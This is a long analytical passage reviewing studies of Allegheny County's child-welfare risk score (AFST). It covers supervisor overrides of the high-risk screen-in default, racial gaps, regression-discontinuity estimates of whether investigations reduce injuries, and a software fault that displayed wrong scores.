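A high override rate is desirable if supervisors are catching the score's mistakes. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation, so a family could score 19 based on its records even when the caller described something trivial. Closing that referral could be sensible, or it could reflect the old habit of judging each call in isolation, which the county adopted the tool to correct.

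Chouldechova and colleagues found the first-year overrides "difficult to explain." They suggested that the model's accuracy might have declined in use, which would justify some of the overrides. They also pointed to the new statewide hotline. County staff handled its calls differently, and the county had not properly fitted the hotline into the scoring process.

Before seeing the AFST score, screeners rated each referral from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for immediate safety. Final decisions followed these ratings much more closely than they followed the score, and the ratings had no clear relationship with the score. Staff were evidently still relying on their own assessments, though these findings don't show whether those assessments were better than the tool's.

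The override rate also depends on where the county sets the cutoff. Chouldechova and colleagues reported a plan to lower it to 16, but the rules the county later published did not include this change. Staff close more referrals at lower scores, so a lower cutoff would probably have raised the override rate even if staff worked the same way.

Staffing could have a similar effect. Cheng and Chouldechova found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that senior workers were far more likely to screen in referrals, even after accounting for the score, so a few retirements might raise the override rate.

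A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because the county's totals would look the same whatever the supervisors' reasons. Supervisors may agree with the score after careful thought, or they may accept the default because writing a justification takes time or because they worry about having their name on a screen-out if a child is later hurt.

Researchers could probably use the county's files to tell good overrides from bad ones. They could sort the supervisors' written reasons and compare them with the caller's allegation, the displayed score and that day's caseload. They would also need to know whether anyone had visited the child first, because closing a referral after a visit is very different from closing it after a phone call. Under the first version of the tool, the county sent about 10 percent of GPS referrals for a field screen.

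Later outcomes would help show whether supervisors chose well, but a low removal rate after overrides would not prove it, because a court is less likely to remove a child whom nobody has investigated. Comparing strict supervisors with lenient ones could avoid this problem if referrals reached them more or less at random. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that hotline staff work in the same office and influence one another's decisions, which makes such a comparison harder.

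The screener's recommendation before each override is the missing record that would be most useful for understanding discretion. In its 2019 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that screeners mainly gathered information for supervisors before the tool was introduced, and took a greater role in recommending decisions afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, describe screeners as already making recommendations in the earlier period. If the county's account is right, screeners gained influence over most referrals at the same time as the rule made high-scoring ones harder to close.

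The workload researchers had both the screener's recommendation and the supervisor's decision for each referral, but they did not report in their draft how often the two differed. It is therefore unclear whether supervisors who overrode high scores were mostly following screeners' recommendations to close the referrals or often acting on their own initiative against the screeners' advice.

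## What changed in screening decisions after the tool arrived

An override rate does not show what staff would have decided without the high-risk protocol. To estimate that, researchers have compared decisions made before August 2016 with later ones. Staff clearly investigated many more of the highest-scoring families in the later period, but it is harder to say how much of the increase came from the default, the score or other changes at the county.

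### The screen-in rate stops falling

The county hired two Stanford University researchers to evaluate the first version of the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children on GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months after launch because the software at first scored a referral only if it could match a child on it to earlier county records. Many newborns have no records even when their parents have long ones, so the referrals without scores were not a random group.

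The share of children screened in was already falling before the tool arrived, and a plain comparison of averages could have mistaken that trend for an effect of the tool. The evaluators therefore also used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the monthly rates before a change and another to the rates after it. Without the terms for the 2015 change in the state's reporting law, their equation is:

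rate = *a* + *bt* + *cP* + *dPs* + error

*t* counts months from the start of the data, *P* is 0 before the tool and 1 after it, and *s* counts months since the tool arrived. The coefficient *c* measures any sudden jump, and *d* measures any change in slope.

The decline stopped when staff began using the tool. This mildly surprised the evaluators, who had expected the tool to change which referrals staff investigated but not how many. The effect was larger for teenagers and for Black children.

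They also looked at whether staff chose better cases to investigate. They called a screen-in accurate if the county took further action after the investigation or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose at first and then fell partway back, with a faster decline for Black children. Counting repeat reports favors the tool, because a repeat call may come from a worried teacher or from a relative in a custody dispute.

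Screen-out accuracy, measured as no new referral within 60 days, may have fallen slightly. Most of the decline was among children aged 4 to 6. The county had just stopped requiring a home visit before screening out children in that age group, which is a more likely cause than the score.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had hoped that screeners would become more consistent with one another. Consistency did not change significantly among the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period, though a modest improvement could easily go undetected in so small a group. The evaluators reported results by age, race and screener but not by risk score, so their first study cannot show how the "mandatory" rule affected the families it covered.

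### A large rise confined to one group

In their 2023 evaluation of the third version, which the county adopted in July 2019, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did separate the results by score. They kept January 2015 to July 2016 as the baseline and scored those referrals with the newer model to compare families with similar scores in both periods. The sample had 31,379 records of children on GPS referrals from the earlier period and 20,114 from late October 2019 to early October 2020. The percentages below are adjusted for the children's age, sex, race and referral history, whether the family was already active with the county, and several other factors.

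| Group | What staff saw in 2019–20 | Screened in, 2015–16 | Screened in, 2019–20 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Notice, default to screen out | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
| Other scores of 1 to 9 | Number, no default | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Other scores of 10 to 14 | Number, no default | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
| Scores of 15 or more outside the high-risk protocol | Number, no default | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
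| High-risk protocol | Notice, default to screen in | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded figures. A rise of 21.4 percentage points, applied to the 5,113 children under the high-risk protocol that year, means that staff investigated roughly 1,100 more children. The screen-in rate across all groups rose by only 1.8 points because staff investigated fewer of the families with lower scores.

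The fourth row of the table matters most for judging the protocol. Nearly all the families in it must have scored 15, 16 or 17, so screeners saw a number near the red end of the bar, but the software set no default. The screen-in rate for these families barely changed. If seeing a high score had been enough to change screeners' decisions, that rate should have risen too, if less steeply.

The raw screen-in rate in the protocol group rose by 31 points, from 51 to 82 percent. About a third of that rise disappears once the regression adjusts for other changes, such as the July 2019 rule on active families.

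The comparison also spans more than three years in which much else changed, and the pandemic began less than five months into the later period. The regression includes a term for referrals made after March 15, 2020, but no statistical control can show what a normal year would have looked like. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge this and attribute the results to the tool and the surrounding policy changes together. Still, it is hard to see how school closures would raise investigations by 21 points for families under the protocol without affecting families with a score of 17. The size of the rise is uncertain, but the protocol very probably caused much of it.

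### Fewer cases accepted for service

After adjustment, the share of investigated GPS children whose cases the county opened, or "accepted for service," fell from 40 to 32 percent. In the high-risk protocol group, it fell from 48.5 to 38.7 percent. If the protocol sent investigators to families who needed help, one might expect the share to rise.

The fall in acceptance does not by itself show that the rule was producing pointless investigations, because acceptance also fell among CPS referrals, from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. The county has to investigate every CPS referral whatever its score, so the high-risk protocol cannot have changed which ones reached an investigator.

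How much of the fall in GPS acceptances is left to explain depends on whether it is compared with the CPS fall in percentage points or in proportion to where each started. In percentage points, GPS acceptances fell by 8.0 and CPS acceptances by 3.8, leaving a gap of 4.2 that the tool might account for. Proportionally, they fell by 20 and 18 percent, which leaves almost nothing. The proportional comparison seems more natural because a general tightening would remove more cases from the group that had more to begin with, but nothing in the data settles the choice.

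A change in state policy probably contributed to both falls. Until March 2019, the county automatically opened a case when an investigation reached its 60th day. After the change, it automatically declined to open one, and acceptances dropped noticeably. The evaluators excluded investigations that ran to 60 days, which were only 0.5 percent of GPS investigations, but the new rule may also have affected how investigators handled the rest.

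Even the direction of the change depends on whether the figures are adjusted. The raw GPS acceptance rate rose slightly, from 36.8 to 38.7 percent. The county counts a referral as accepted if it joins an open case, and by 2019 staff were screening in far more of these referrals. This is probably why the raw and adjusted figures differ.

Removals show a similar pattern. The adjusted risk of removal within 180 days of an investigation fell by a third for both groups, from 8.0 to 5.3 percent for GPS children and from 4.4 to 2.9 percent for CPS children. Something other than the score was evidently reducing removals across the county.

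Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince saw better evidence for the tool in repeat referrals of the same child. After a screen-in, the chance of a new referral that the county both investigated and accepted for service within 180 days rose by 2.8 percentage points. After a screen-out it fell by 2.7 points, and after a CPS referral it did not change. They read this as a sign that staff had become better at telling higher-risk families from lower-risk ones. But staff also used the tool to decide whether to investigate the second referral, and a family that scores high once will probably score high again, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy may only reflect the consistency of the score.

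Removals after a screen-out are a better test, since a court makes the decision without seeing the score. In the high-risk protocol group, courts removed 7.1 percent of screened-out children within 180 days in the earlier period (about 240 of 3,399) and 2.8 percent in the later one (about 26 of 928). Part of this fall reflects the countywide decline, because the rate also roughly halved for screened-out children in the group just below the protocol. The numbers were too small for the evaluators to run their full regression.

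### Black and white families before and after

A countywide trend is less of a problem when a study compares two groups of families, as long as the trend affects both groups alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues used this idea in their July 2026 article to study whether the AFST changed the gap between Black and white families. Two of the authors built the tool, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company. The county did not commission the analysis, according to the disclosure in the group's 2024 working paper.

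They classed a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child, and as white if it included a white child and no Black one. They excluded families with an active case, which avoids the change of rule that complicates the second Stanford evaluation. They also stopped in September 2019, early enough to follow every family for six months before the pandemic. Their main equation is:

*y* = *β*₀ Black + *β*₁ Post + *β*₂ (Black × Post) + controls + error

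The outcome *y* is 1 if staff screened the referral in and 0 if not, and "Post" is 1 after the tool arrived. If staff had become stricter with everyone, *β*₁ would reflect that. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how much the gap between Black and white families changed.

Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black referral than a white one. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent, after the tool arrived. Some of the original gap reflected differences in allegations, children's ages, family size and predicted risk. Among referrals alike in these respects, the gap was 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1, or 48 percent.

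Most of the change was among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the racial gap of 9.2 points narrowed by 6.0, or 65 percent. The gap also narrowed at lower scores, but by varying amounts. Yearly estimates show that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again, while the gap among the highest scores stayed narrower. This pattern suggests that the high-risk protocol caused the narrowing, because a general change in the county's attitudes to race would explain it only if the change were strongest among the same families the protocol covered.

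The second Stanford evaluation supports this with later data and the actual protocol groups. After adjustment, staff screened in 51.6 percent of white children and 58.7 percent of Black children in the high-risk group before the tool, and about 78 percent of each in 2019–20. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant narrowing in any other score group. The gap in the high-risk group closed because the investigation rate rose more for white children (27 percentage points) than for Black children (19 points), not because staff investigated fewer Black children. Any rule that pushes everyone toward investigation will shrink gaps in this way, since the rates must be equal if every child is investigated.

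The gap can also narrow among children with the same score while widening overall. In the raw figures from the second Stanford evaluation, the gap between Black and white children on GPS referrals rose from 7 points to 13. The most likely reason is that more of the Black children were in groups whose screen-in rates had risen, such as the high-risk protocol group and active families. The adjusted comparison doesn't show this because it measures only whether staff treated similar children alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a narrower raw gap, but for an earlier period and without active families.

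### Weak points in the comparison by race

The design assumes that without the tool the gap would have stayed on its earlier course. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the years before 2016, which supports this assumption, though their quarterly estimates are noisy. They also write that, as far as they know, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in how the county screened or investigated referrals.

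That is hard to reconcile with the Stanford evaluations, which describe new field screen rules and a larger role for screeners beginning at about the same time. The field screen rules are more likely to have hidden some of the narrowing than to have caused it, because they required fewer field screens, and screeners had been more inclined to screen in Black children when none was required.

The score groups also don't match the protocol exactly. To compare years fairly, the researchers recalculated every score from 2013 onwards with the third version of the model, but staff saw scores from that version only in the last three months of the study. A family in the 18-to-20 group might have scored 16 on the version in use at the time, so the default would not have applied. The grouping also ignores the age condition. Such mismatches usually make an effect look smaller, so the true change under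 the protocol could be larger than 6 points. The published estimate is for families with high recalculated scores, not for families who got the default.

The researchers also estimated how much of the gap was unwarranted, using a method developed for Michigan data. They compared Black and white children with the same potential for later maltreatment, measured as removal within six months if left at home. The method gives only a range because nobody can observe that outcome for children whom staff investigated, and referrals were not assigned to screeners at random. The unwarranted gap was about 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 points after it, and the reduction was again largest among the highest scores.

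Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners and found that racial gaps varied much less from one screener to another after the tool arrived, mainly because the few screeners with very large gaps moved closer to the rest. The first Stanford evaluation found no gain in consistency among its 11 screeners, but it measured different things and required many more referrals per screener. Rittenhouse and colleagues included anyone with at least 20 referrals in each period, and a racial gap calculated from 20 referrals is mostly chance.

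### Home removals, with abuse referrals as a control

Investigators and judges do not see the score, so the AFST can affect removals only by changing which families staff investigate. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those involving white children to lead to removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that this gap narrowed by 1.9 points after the tool arrived.

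Other county efforts to reduce racial disparities could have produced the same result. To check, the researchers used CPS referrals as a control group. If a new policy had made investigators or judges more even-handed, the racial gap in removals should have narrowed for CPS referrals as well. It narrowed by only about 0.1 points, compared with about 1.8 for GPS referrals over the same years. The 1.7-point difference is the tool's estimated effect, equal to 48 percent of the earlier GPS gap.

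This is the most careful estimate in the article, but it is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a 95 percent confidence interval would just include zero. CPS records from before 2015 no longer exist, so the data cover less than two years before the tool arrived. The comparison also assumes that racial gaps in abuse cases and neglect cases would have moved together without the tool. The researchers could not apply this check to their main finding about screening, because staff screened in every CPS referral both before and after the tool arrived.

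A smaller gap in removals could mean that courts removed fewer Black children or more white ones. The researchers lean toward the second as at least a partial explanation, because the tool seems to have led to more white families at high risk of removal being investigated.

### Missed dangers and extra investigations

Rittenhouse and colleagues next asked whether children of both races were better off. They counted missed dangers, meaning referrals that were screened out but followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of white referrals (a 22 percent drop) and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of Black referrals (an 11 percent drop). The improvement came from referrals with scores of 18 to 20, and the rate hardly changed at lower scores.

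Investigations with no removal within six months fell 4 percent overall for each race. They fell only among families with low and medium scores and rose among those scoring 18 to 20, as one would expect from a rule that makes investigation the default for those families. The rate of investigations that substantiated no allegation, the researchers' other measure, fell in every score group.

A drop in missed dangers is partly an automatic result of investigating more families, because the count includes only children whom staff screened out. A county that investigated every family would have no missed dangers. So the reduction among the highest scores and the additional investigations there have to be judged together.

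The general decline in removals also weakens the finding on missed dangers. The researchers correctly point out that investigations without a removal became more common among CPS referrals, so a countywide trend cannot explain why they became less common among GPS referrals. But the same figures imply that removals within six months of a CPS referral fell by about 25 percent for white families and 20 percent for Black families. If courts were removing fewer children everywhere, they would also have removed fewer of the children whom staff had screened out, even if staff had made the same decisions. The decline in removals among screened-out children was similar in size. High-scoring families have the most removals, so a general decline would also show up mainly among them. The protocol may well have caught some dangers that staff would have missed, but the before-and-after figures do not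 show how many.

The researchers conclude that families of both races probably benefited. They argue that the tool would have been harmful overall only if the harm from extra investigations of high-scoring families outweighed the combined benefits of missing fewer dangers in those families and unnecessarily investigating fewer others. They consider this unlikely because a high-risk family may get useful services from an investigation even if no child is removed, and they see no reason why an investigation would hurt such a family more than another.

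One possible reason is that high-scoring families have often been investigated before. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that in a Colorado county with a similar tool, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year. Another visit may reveal little new, but it still takes up an investigator's time and frightens the children.

### A score without a default

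Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in that Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Vaithianathan and her colleagues developed the tool, which, like the AFST, used a scale of 1 to 20 to predict removal within two years. The county's staff decide in teams of about five, including at least one supervisor. Teams could look up the score for about half of the families, chosen at random, and saw no score for the rest. Consulting the score was voluntary, no score triggered a default decision, and nobody needed permission to disagree with it. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

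The trial, which included 4,681 children, directly estimated the effect of the score alone. Seeing the score did not change the overall investigation rate, which was about 30 percent, or raise the rate for high-scoring children. Teams were about as likely to investigate a high-scoring child as a low-scoring one, whether or not they could see the score.

Yet children seem to have benefited. Those in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, though this is significant only at the 10 percent level. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way they combined them. The researchers infer from the teams' discussion notes that the score summarized a family's history and left staff more time to think about what had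 changed since. A team might see a score of 19, recognize that it came from events five years earlier, and close the referral because nothing in the new call was alarming.

Staff with the score also investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children, and did so at about the same rate as for other low-scoring children. The Colorado result rests on only 170 Black children, so it is suggestive at best. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed because investigations increased, and it narrowed most among the highest-scoring children.

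Grimon and Mills also simulated what would have happened if the county had forced staff to investigate whenever the score was above a threshold. They conclude that staff who could see the score and decide freely would probably have done better than under that mandate, for both children's safety and equity. This is the closest thing to a direct argument against a rule like Allegheny's, but it has two limits. The researchers could not legally or practically test automatic decisions on real families, and they modeled a mandate without supervisor overrides.

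### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

The Colorado trial shows that a high score need not lead to more investigations. Evidence from bail courts suggests that a recommendation can change decisions even when the score stays the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied judges who already received a predicted risk for each defendant and then began to receive recommendations in some cases. The recommendations began in Kentucky in June 2011 for defendants below a risk cutoff, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of an earlier version of the paper. Because the prediction did not change, any effect had to come from the recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

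Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation. The recommendation therefore changes what the judge is willing to do without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

Child welfare supervisors face similar pressures, but the two county protocols should affect them differently. A supervisor who closes a low-risk referral can point to the default if something later goes wrong, much as the Kentucky judges could. The high-risk protocol makes a screen-out riskier for the supervisor, who has to override the software in writing. If the child is later hurt, the file will show both the warning and who overrode it.

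The second Stanford evaluation gives a rough idea of how strong each default is. Investigations fell by 7.4 points under the low-risk protocol and by 4.6 points among other families with scores of 1 to 9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They rose by 21.4 points under the high-risk protocol but hardly changed in the group just below it. The low-risk default, which staff can change without extra approval, seems to have had little effect, while the high-risk default, which requires a sign-off to change, seems to have had a large one. Another possible reason for the gap is that staff may find a warning of high risk harder to ignore than an assurance of low risk, since a missed danger can end in a child's death.

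The difference between Allegheny's effect and Colorado's does not measure the effect of the default, because the sites and studies also differed in other ways. The Colorado teams discussed each referral together and investigated a smaller share, and their tool did not use the current allegation. The Colorado trial was randomized, whereas the Allegheny studies compare different years. The Kentucky study does separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, but it examines judges' bail decisions, and the recommendation favored leniency.

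The high-risk protocol replaces the numerical score with a notice that combines a coarse warning, a preset answer and the need for a supervisor's written override. Separating the effects of these features would require an experiment in which some high-scoring referrals got only the number, some got a default that anyone could change, and some got a default that could be changed only with a supervisor's sign-off. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that randomization was not possible in Allegheny. Comparing families just above and just below the cutoff can hold predicted risk nearly constant, but it still measures only the combined effect of the warning, the default and the sign-off.

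## Families just above and just below the cutoff

A family that scores 18 may have almost the same records as one that scores 17. An extra jail booking or an old referral can move a family from one score to the next. But if the referral includes a young enough child, the county investigates the family that scores 18 by default, while hotline staff decide whether to investigate the one that scores 17. Researchers can therefore compare families on either side of the cutoff almost as if the county had assigned the default at random.

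Comparing families just above and just below the cutoff is an example of what statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. An early study from 1960 used this method to compare the career plans of students who had narrowly won or missed a scholarship. In a guide for medical researchers, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) cite a review that found more than 325 medical studies using the method. They say its results are often more credible than those of other non-randomized methods.

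The usual alternative is to compare investigated children with other children and adjust for the differences. Trocmé's *Missed opportunity in addressing child and family risk factors following CPS investigations?* reviews one such study, which compared 164 children investigated between the ages of four and eight with 431 children from similar backgrounds, adjusting for differences measured at age four. But staff investigate the families that worry them most, often because of something the caller said that no survey recorded, so investigated children could fare worse than the others even if the investigations helped them.

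### Getting close enough to the cutoff

Families that score 18 are still slightly riskier, on average, than families that score 17, so a plain comparison would mix the effect of the default with that difference in risk. *Comparing Inference Approaches for RD Designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare, 2017) describes two ways to deal with this. Researchers can use only the cases nearest the cutoff and treat them as randomly assigned, which leaves few cases to study. More often, they fit a line or curve to the cases on each side, extend both to the cutoff and measure the gap between them. This estimate depends on the lines or curves having the right shape.

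In Allegheny, the 1-to-20 score is too coarse for either approach to work well. Researchers can instead use the predicted probability behind it, which is fine enough to separate a family that barely reached 18 from one that nearly reached 19.

The comparison would fail if staff could move families across the cutoff. A screener who wanted an investigation might list an extra adult with a long record to raise the score, but would have to guess how close the family was to the cutoff. If many screeners did this, researchers would find unusually many referrals just above 18 and unusually few just below.

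The county's rules also allow two checks. Staff must investigate every CPS referral, whatever score the software gives it, so injuries in those families should not change abruptly at a score of 18. Injuries also should not change abruptly there in families whose only children are 17 years old, because the protocol's age condition excludes these families. A sudden change in either group would mean that something other than the default was affecting the results.

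### Allowing for overrides

Supervisors override the default to investigate for some families above the cutoff, and staff choose to investigate many families below it. Most families would have had the same decision on either side, so the difference in injuries between the two sides understates the effect of an investigation.

To correct for this, researchers divide the difference in outcomes by the jump in the screen-in rate:

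effect of an investigation = (injury rate just above − injury rate just below) ÷ (screen-in rate just above − screen-in rate just below)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Just below the cutoff, staff investigate 60 percent of families, and 8.0 percent of families have an injured child within two months. Just above it, staff investigate 75 percent, and 7.4 percent have an injured child. The injury rate is therefore 0.6 points lower above the cutoff, and the investigation rate is 15 points, or 0.15, higher. Dividing −0.6 points by 0.15 gives −4 points.

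The reason for dividing is easier to see with 1,000 families on each side:

| Families in the invented example | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that staff would investigate anyway | Investigated | Investigated |
| 150 whose investigation depends on the default | Screened out | Investigated |
| 250 that supervisors would decline even with the default | Screened out | Screened out |

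A child is injured in 80 families below the cutoff and in 74 above it, which is six fewer. The default changes nothing for the 600 or the 250 families, so all six avoided injuries must be among the 150 families, or 4 percent of that group.

The calculation assumes that the default affects children's health only by causing investigations. This is mostly plausible, because investigators never see the score and, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note in their study of racial disparities, they have little chance to interact with screeners, who work in a separate office. Field screens may be an exception, since a supervisor considering an override might first send someone to visit the child. If such visits prevent injuries, the estimated effect of investigations will wrongly include that benefit.

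The jump in Allegheny's screen-in rate at the cutoff is probably larger than 15 points. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reported adjusted screen-in rates for the high-risk protocol group and the group just below it. Those rates are consistent with a jump of about 20 points, though they are averages over wide groups rather than measurements at the cutoff.

The sample also has to be large, because injuries are uncommon. With 1,000 families on each side, chance alone would produce a gap larger than 0.6 points over half the time. A 0.6-point gap would be statistically significant by the usual standard only with about 15,000 families on each side, and the county received fewer than 12,000 GPS referrals across all scores in 2017. A study in Allegheny could reliably detect only an effect larger than the invented one.

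### Fewer injuries and more preventive care

In a 2024 draft of their study of racial disparities, Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote that the costs and benefits of an investigation were unknown, and mentioned another project under way on children at the threshold of the high-risk protocol. Rittenhouse and two other economists, David Simon and Lindsey Lacey, released the results of that project in October 2025 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

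Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found that children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the referral than children just below it. The results were similar across sex, race and age. An investigation also made it more likely that a parent would go to jail. The paper's abstract shows that investigations helped on average, but it doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

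The finding on race affects how to interpret the before-and-after studies, in which the racial gap among high-scoring families closed because staff investigated more children, especially white children. If investigations near the cutoff help Black and white children about equally, closing the gap this way looks better than if the extra investigations did nothing for children. But subgroup comparisons are usually imprecise, so researchers could miss a moderate difference between races.

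### Could fewer injuries mean fewer doctor's visits?

Health records include an injury only if someone takes the child to be treated. Parents under investigation might avoid the emergency room because they fear that a doctor will report them, so recorded injuries could fall while actual injuries stayed the same. According to an article from the University of Toronto's Munk School, investigations cause stress and fear and can lead families to avoid seeking help even when no child is removed.

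Parents who were avoiding doctors would probably skip check-ups too, so the rise in preventive care is evidence against this explanation. But a worried parent might take a healthy child to a check-up to make a good impression, then keep the child at home when bruised. Injuries too serious to leave untreated, such as broken bones, would be a better test. The true fall in injuries could also be larger than the measured one, because an investigator who sends a child to a doctor may reveal an injury that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

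Some of the extra preventive care may be part of the investigation itself. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Recommendations for Act 33* (2022), named for the state law on reviewing child deaths and near-deaths, describes a project to have a medical professional examine young children before the county closes an investigation. The project concentrates on children under three, so if it explained the whole increase, the effect should be much stronger for the youngest children. But Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey found similar effects across ages. An examination the county arranges can still help a child, but it is weaker evidence that parents have changed how they look after their children.

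### Why the researchers credit the investigation

Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey conclude from their analysis of mechanisms that the investigation itself explains the improvement in health. They rule out two other explanations: removal of the child, such as to foster care, and a parent's involvement with the criminal justice system, such as being jailed for violence.

Rough arithmetic supports them if the effect is fairly large. Under the first version of the AFST, about 9 percent of GPS investigations led to a removal within 90 days. Suppose the same share of the extra investigations led to a removal, and injuries fell by the invented 4 points. Removal could explain the whole fall only if nearly half of the removed children would otherwise have been hurt within two months, which is unlikely when the rate for all families is 8 percent. But if injuries fell by only 1 point, removal could explain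 the whole fall if about one in nine of those children would otherwise have been hurt.

Researchers also cannot answer the question by dropping the removed children and comparing the rest. An investigation affects which children courts remove, so the remaining children on the two sides of the cutoff would no longer be alike.

If investigations themselves improve outcomes, they may do so by making parents more careful or by directing them to help. *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents* (Grimon 2026), which Allegheny County's *Research/Working Papers* page lists among studies using the county's data, provides some evidence that parents are directed to help. Some investigators intervene in families more readily than others, and Grimon used this variation to estimate how intervention affects mothers. Intervention increased their enrollment in mental health and substance abuse treatment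 for a year, even when nobody had ordered them to attend. The study covers what the county does once an investigator is involved, so it doesn't show what happens to a family that gets only a visit and a few questions.

### Whose investigations the result describes

The estimate applies to families near the cutoff that staff investigate only because of the default, like the 150 in the example. These are the right families for judging whether the present rule is useful, because they are the ones whose treatment it changes.

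The study provides much less evidence about the families that supervisors screen out despite the default. If supervisors choose well, investigating these families would prevent fewer injuries than the study found. If supervisors override mainly because the office is busy, the benefit might be about the same. The county therefore can't use this result to argue that banning overrides would make children safer.

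The result also doesn't cover families that staff would investigate with or without the rule. The calls about these families may be the most alarming, and investigations may protect their children the most. The result doesn't describe families with a score of 20 either, because they are too far from the cutoff.

The study is more informative about small changes to the cutoff. If the county extended the default to scores of 17, the newly affected families would closely resemble those in the study. But if the extra investigations replaced some investigations of low-scoring families, a comparison at 18 would not capture injuries to those families' children.

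The default may not be the only way to get these benefits. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, injuries fell without any default, and the benefits appeared to be greatest for children in the top fifth of risk scores. In Allegheny, the added investigations helped on average, but a supervisor with better information might have picked out the families that needed them and left more of the others alone.

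### The cost of declining an investigation

For families near the cutoff, screening out a referral can lead to harm that supervisors rarely see. In the invented example, investigation reduces injuries by 4 percentage points, so for every 25 families investigated because of the default, one avoids a child's injury in the next two months. The other 24 go through the investigation without that benefit, though some may gain in other ways. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the injuries are. Most people would accept 25 investigations to prevent a fractured skull, but not to prevent a cut finger.

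It also depends on how much the investigation burdens the families, little of which shows up in medical records. The sociologist Fong, who observed investigations in Connecticut for a 2020 article, describes multiple home visits in which investigators collect information about many parts of a family's private life. In a later Council on Contemporary Families brief, *The Tool We Have*, Fong writes that agencies nationwide deem more than 80 percent of reports unfounded. The share may be lower among high-scoring families, but many of them will still go through these visits without a finding against them.

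Some researchers have found signs of lasting harm. Guts and Growth's blog post *How Helpful is a Referral to Child Protective Services* (2023) summarizes a study by Evangelist and colleagues of children born in 20 American cities. Contact with child protective services was associated with worse mental health at age 15 and an 88 percent increase in smoking. The researchers weighted the data to make the families more comparable, but they had no cutoff that would let them compare families just above and just below it, so reported families may have had worse problems from the start. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Allegheny study, though it covers harms that a two-month count of injuries would miss.

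The increase in jailed parents is hard to classify as a benefit or a harm. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey suggest that investigators detect crime in the home, and jailing a parent who beats a child may protect that child. But if the parent is jailed for an old warrant or drug possession, the child may lose a caregiver and the household may lose income, with little gain in safety.

Grimon's results on mothers are also mixed. Intervention did not reduce their earnings or employment, but in borderline cases it could keep families involved with social services for years. The AFST uses child welfare history to predict risk, so an investigation triggered by the screen-in default may also raise the family's score the next time someone reports them.

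## Whether overrides correct the score's mistakes

The comparison at the cutoff suggests that the extra investigations helped children on average. But a supervisor who overrides the default is judging that a family is an exception, and the average doesn't show how often that judgment is right. Two groups of researchers have used data from the first version of the tool to study whether hotline staff depart from the score in the right cases.

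### A fault that displayed wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues based their 2020 study on a software fault that lasted from the tool's launch until late 2017. The software looks up a family's records while the screener waits. During those months, some lookups, including those of child welfare history, returned zero when the true figure was higher. The model could therefore score a mother with five earlier referrals as if she had none.

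The researchers later reran the model with the right inputs to find the score staff should have seen for each referral. They describe the displayed scores as mostly equal or very close to the corrected ones. The scores were usually close, but they matched exactly in only 22 percent of the 10,946 referrals in a 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent, though only about 10 percent were off by more than five points.

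Small errors mattered a great deal near the cutoff, because they decided whether the "mandatory" alert appeared:

| Referrals in the 2022 reanalysis | Alert displayed | No alert displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Should have had the alert | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have had it | 41 | 8,056 |

For most of the tool's first year and a half, staff did not need an override to close about two thirds of the referrals the rule was meant to cover. Early override rates based on corrected scores therefore include many families whose referrals were not screened in by default.

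### Which score the decisions followed

Hotline staff's decisions tracked the corrected score more closely than the displayed one. This suggests that they did not have a strong automation bias, the habit of following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Staff investigated around 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those with the lowest corrected scores. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest.

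Investigators' findings seemed to support this. Among the families they investigated in the same 11-to-15 band, they opened a case on more than half of those whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

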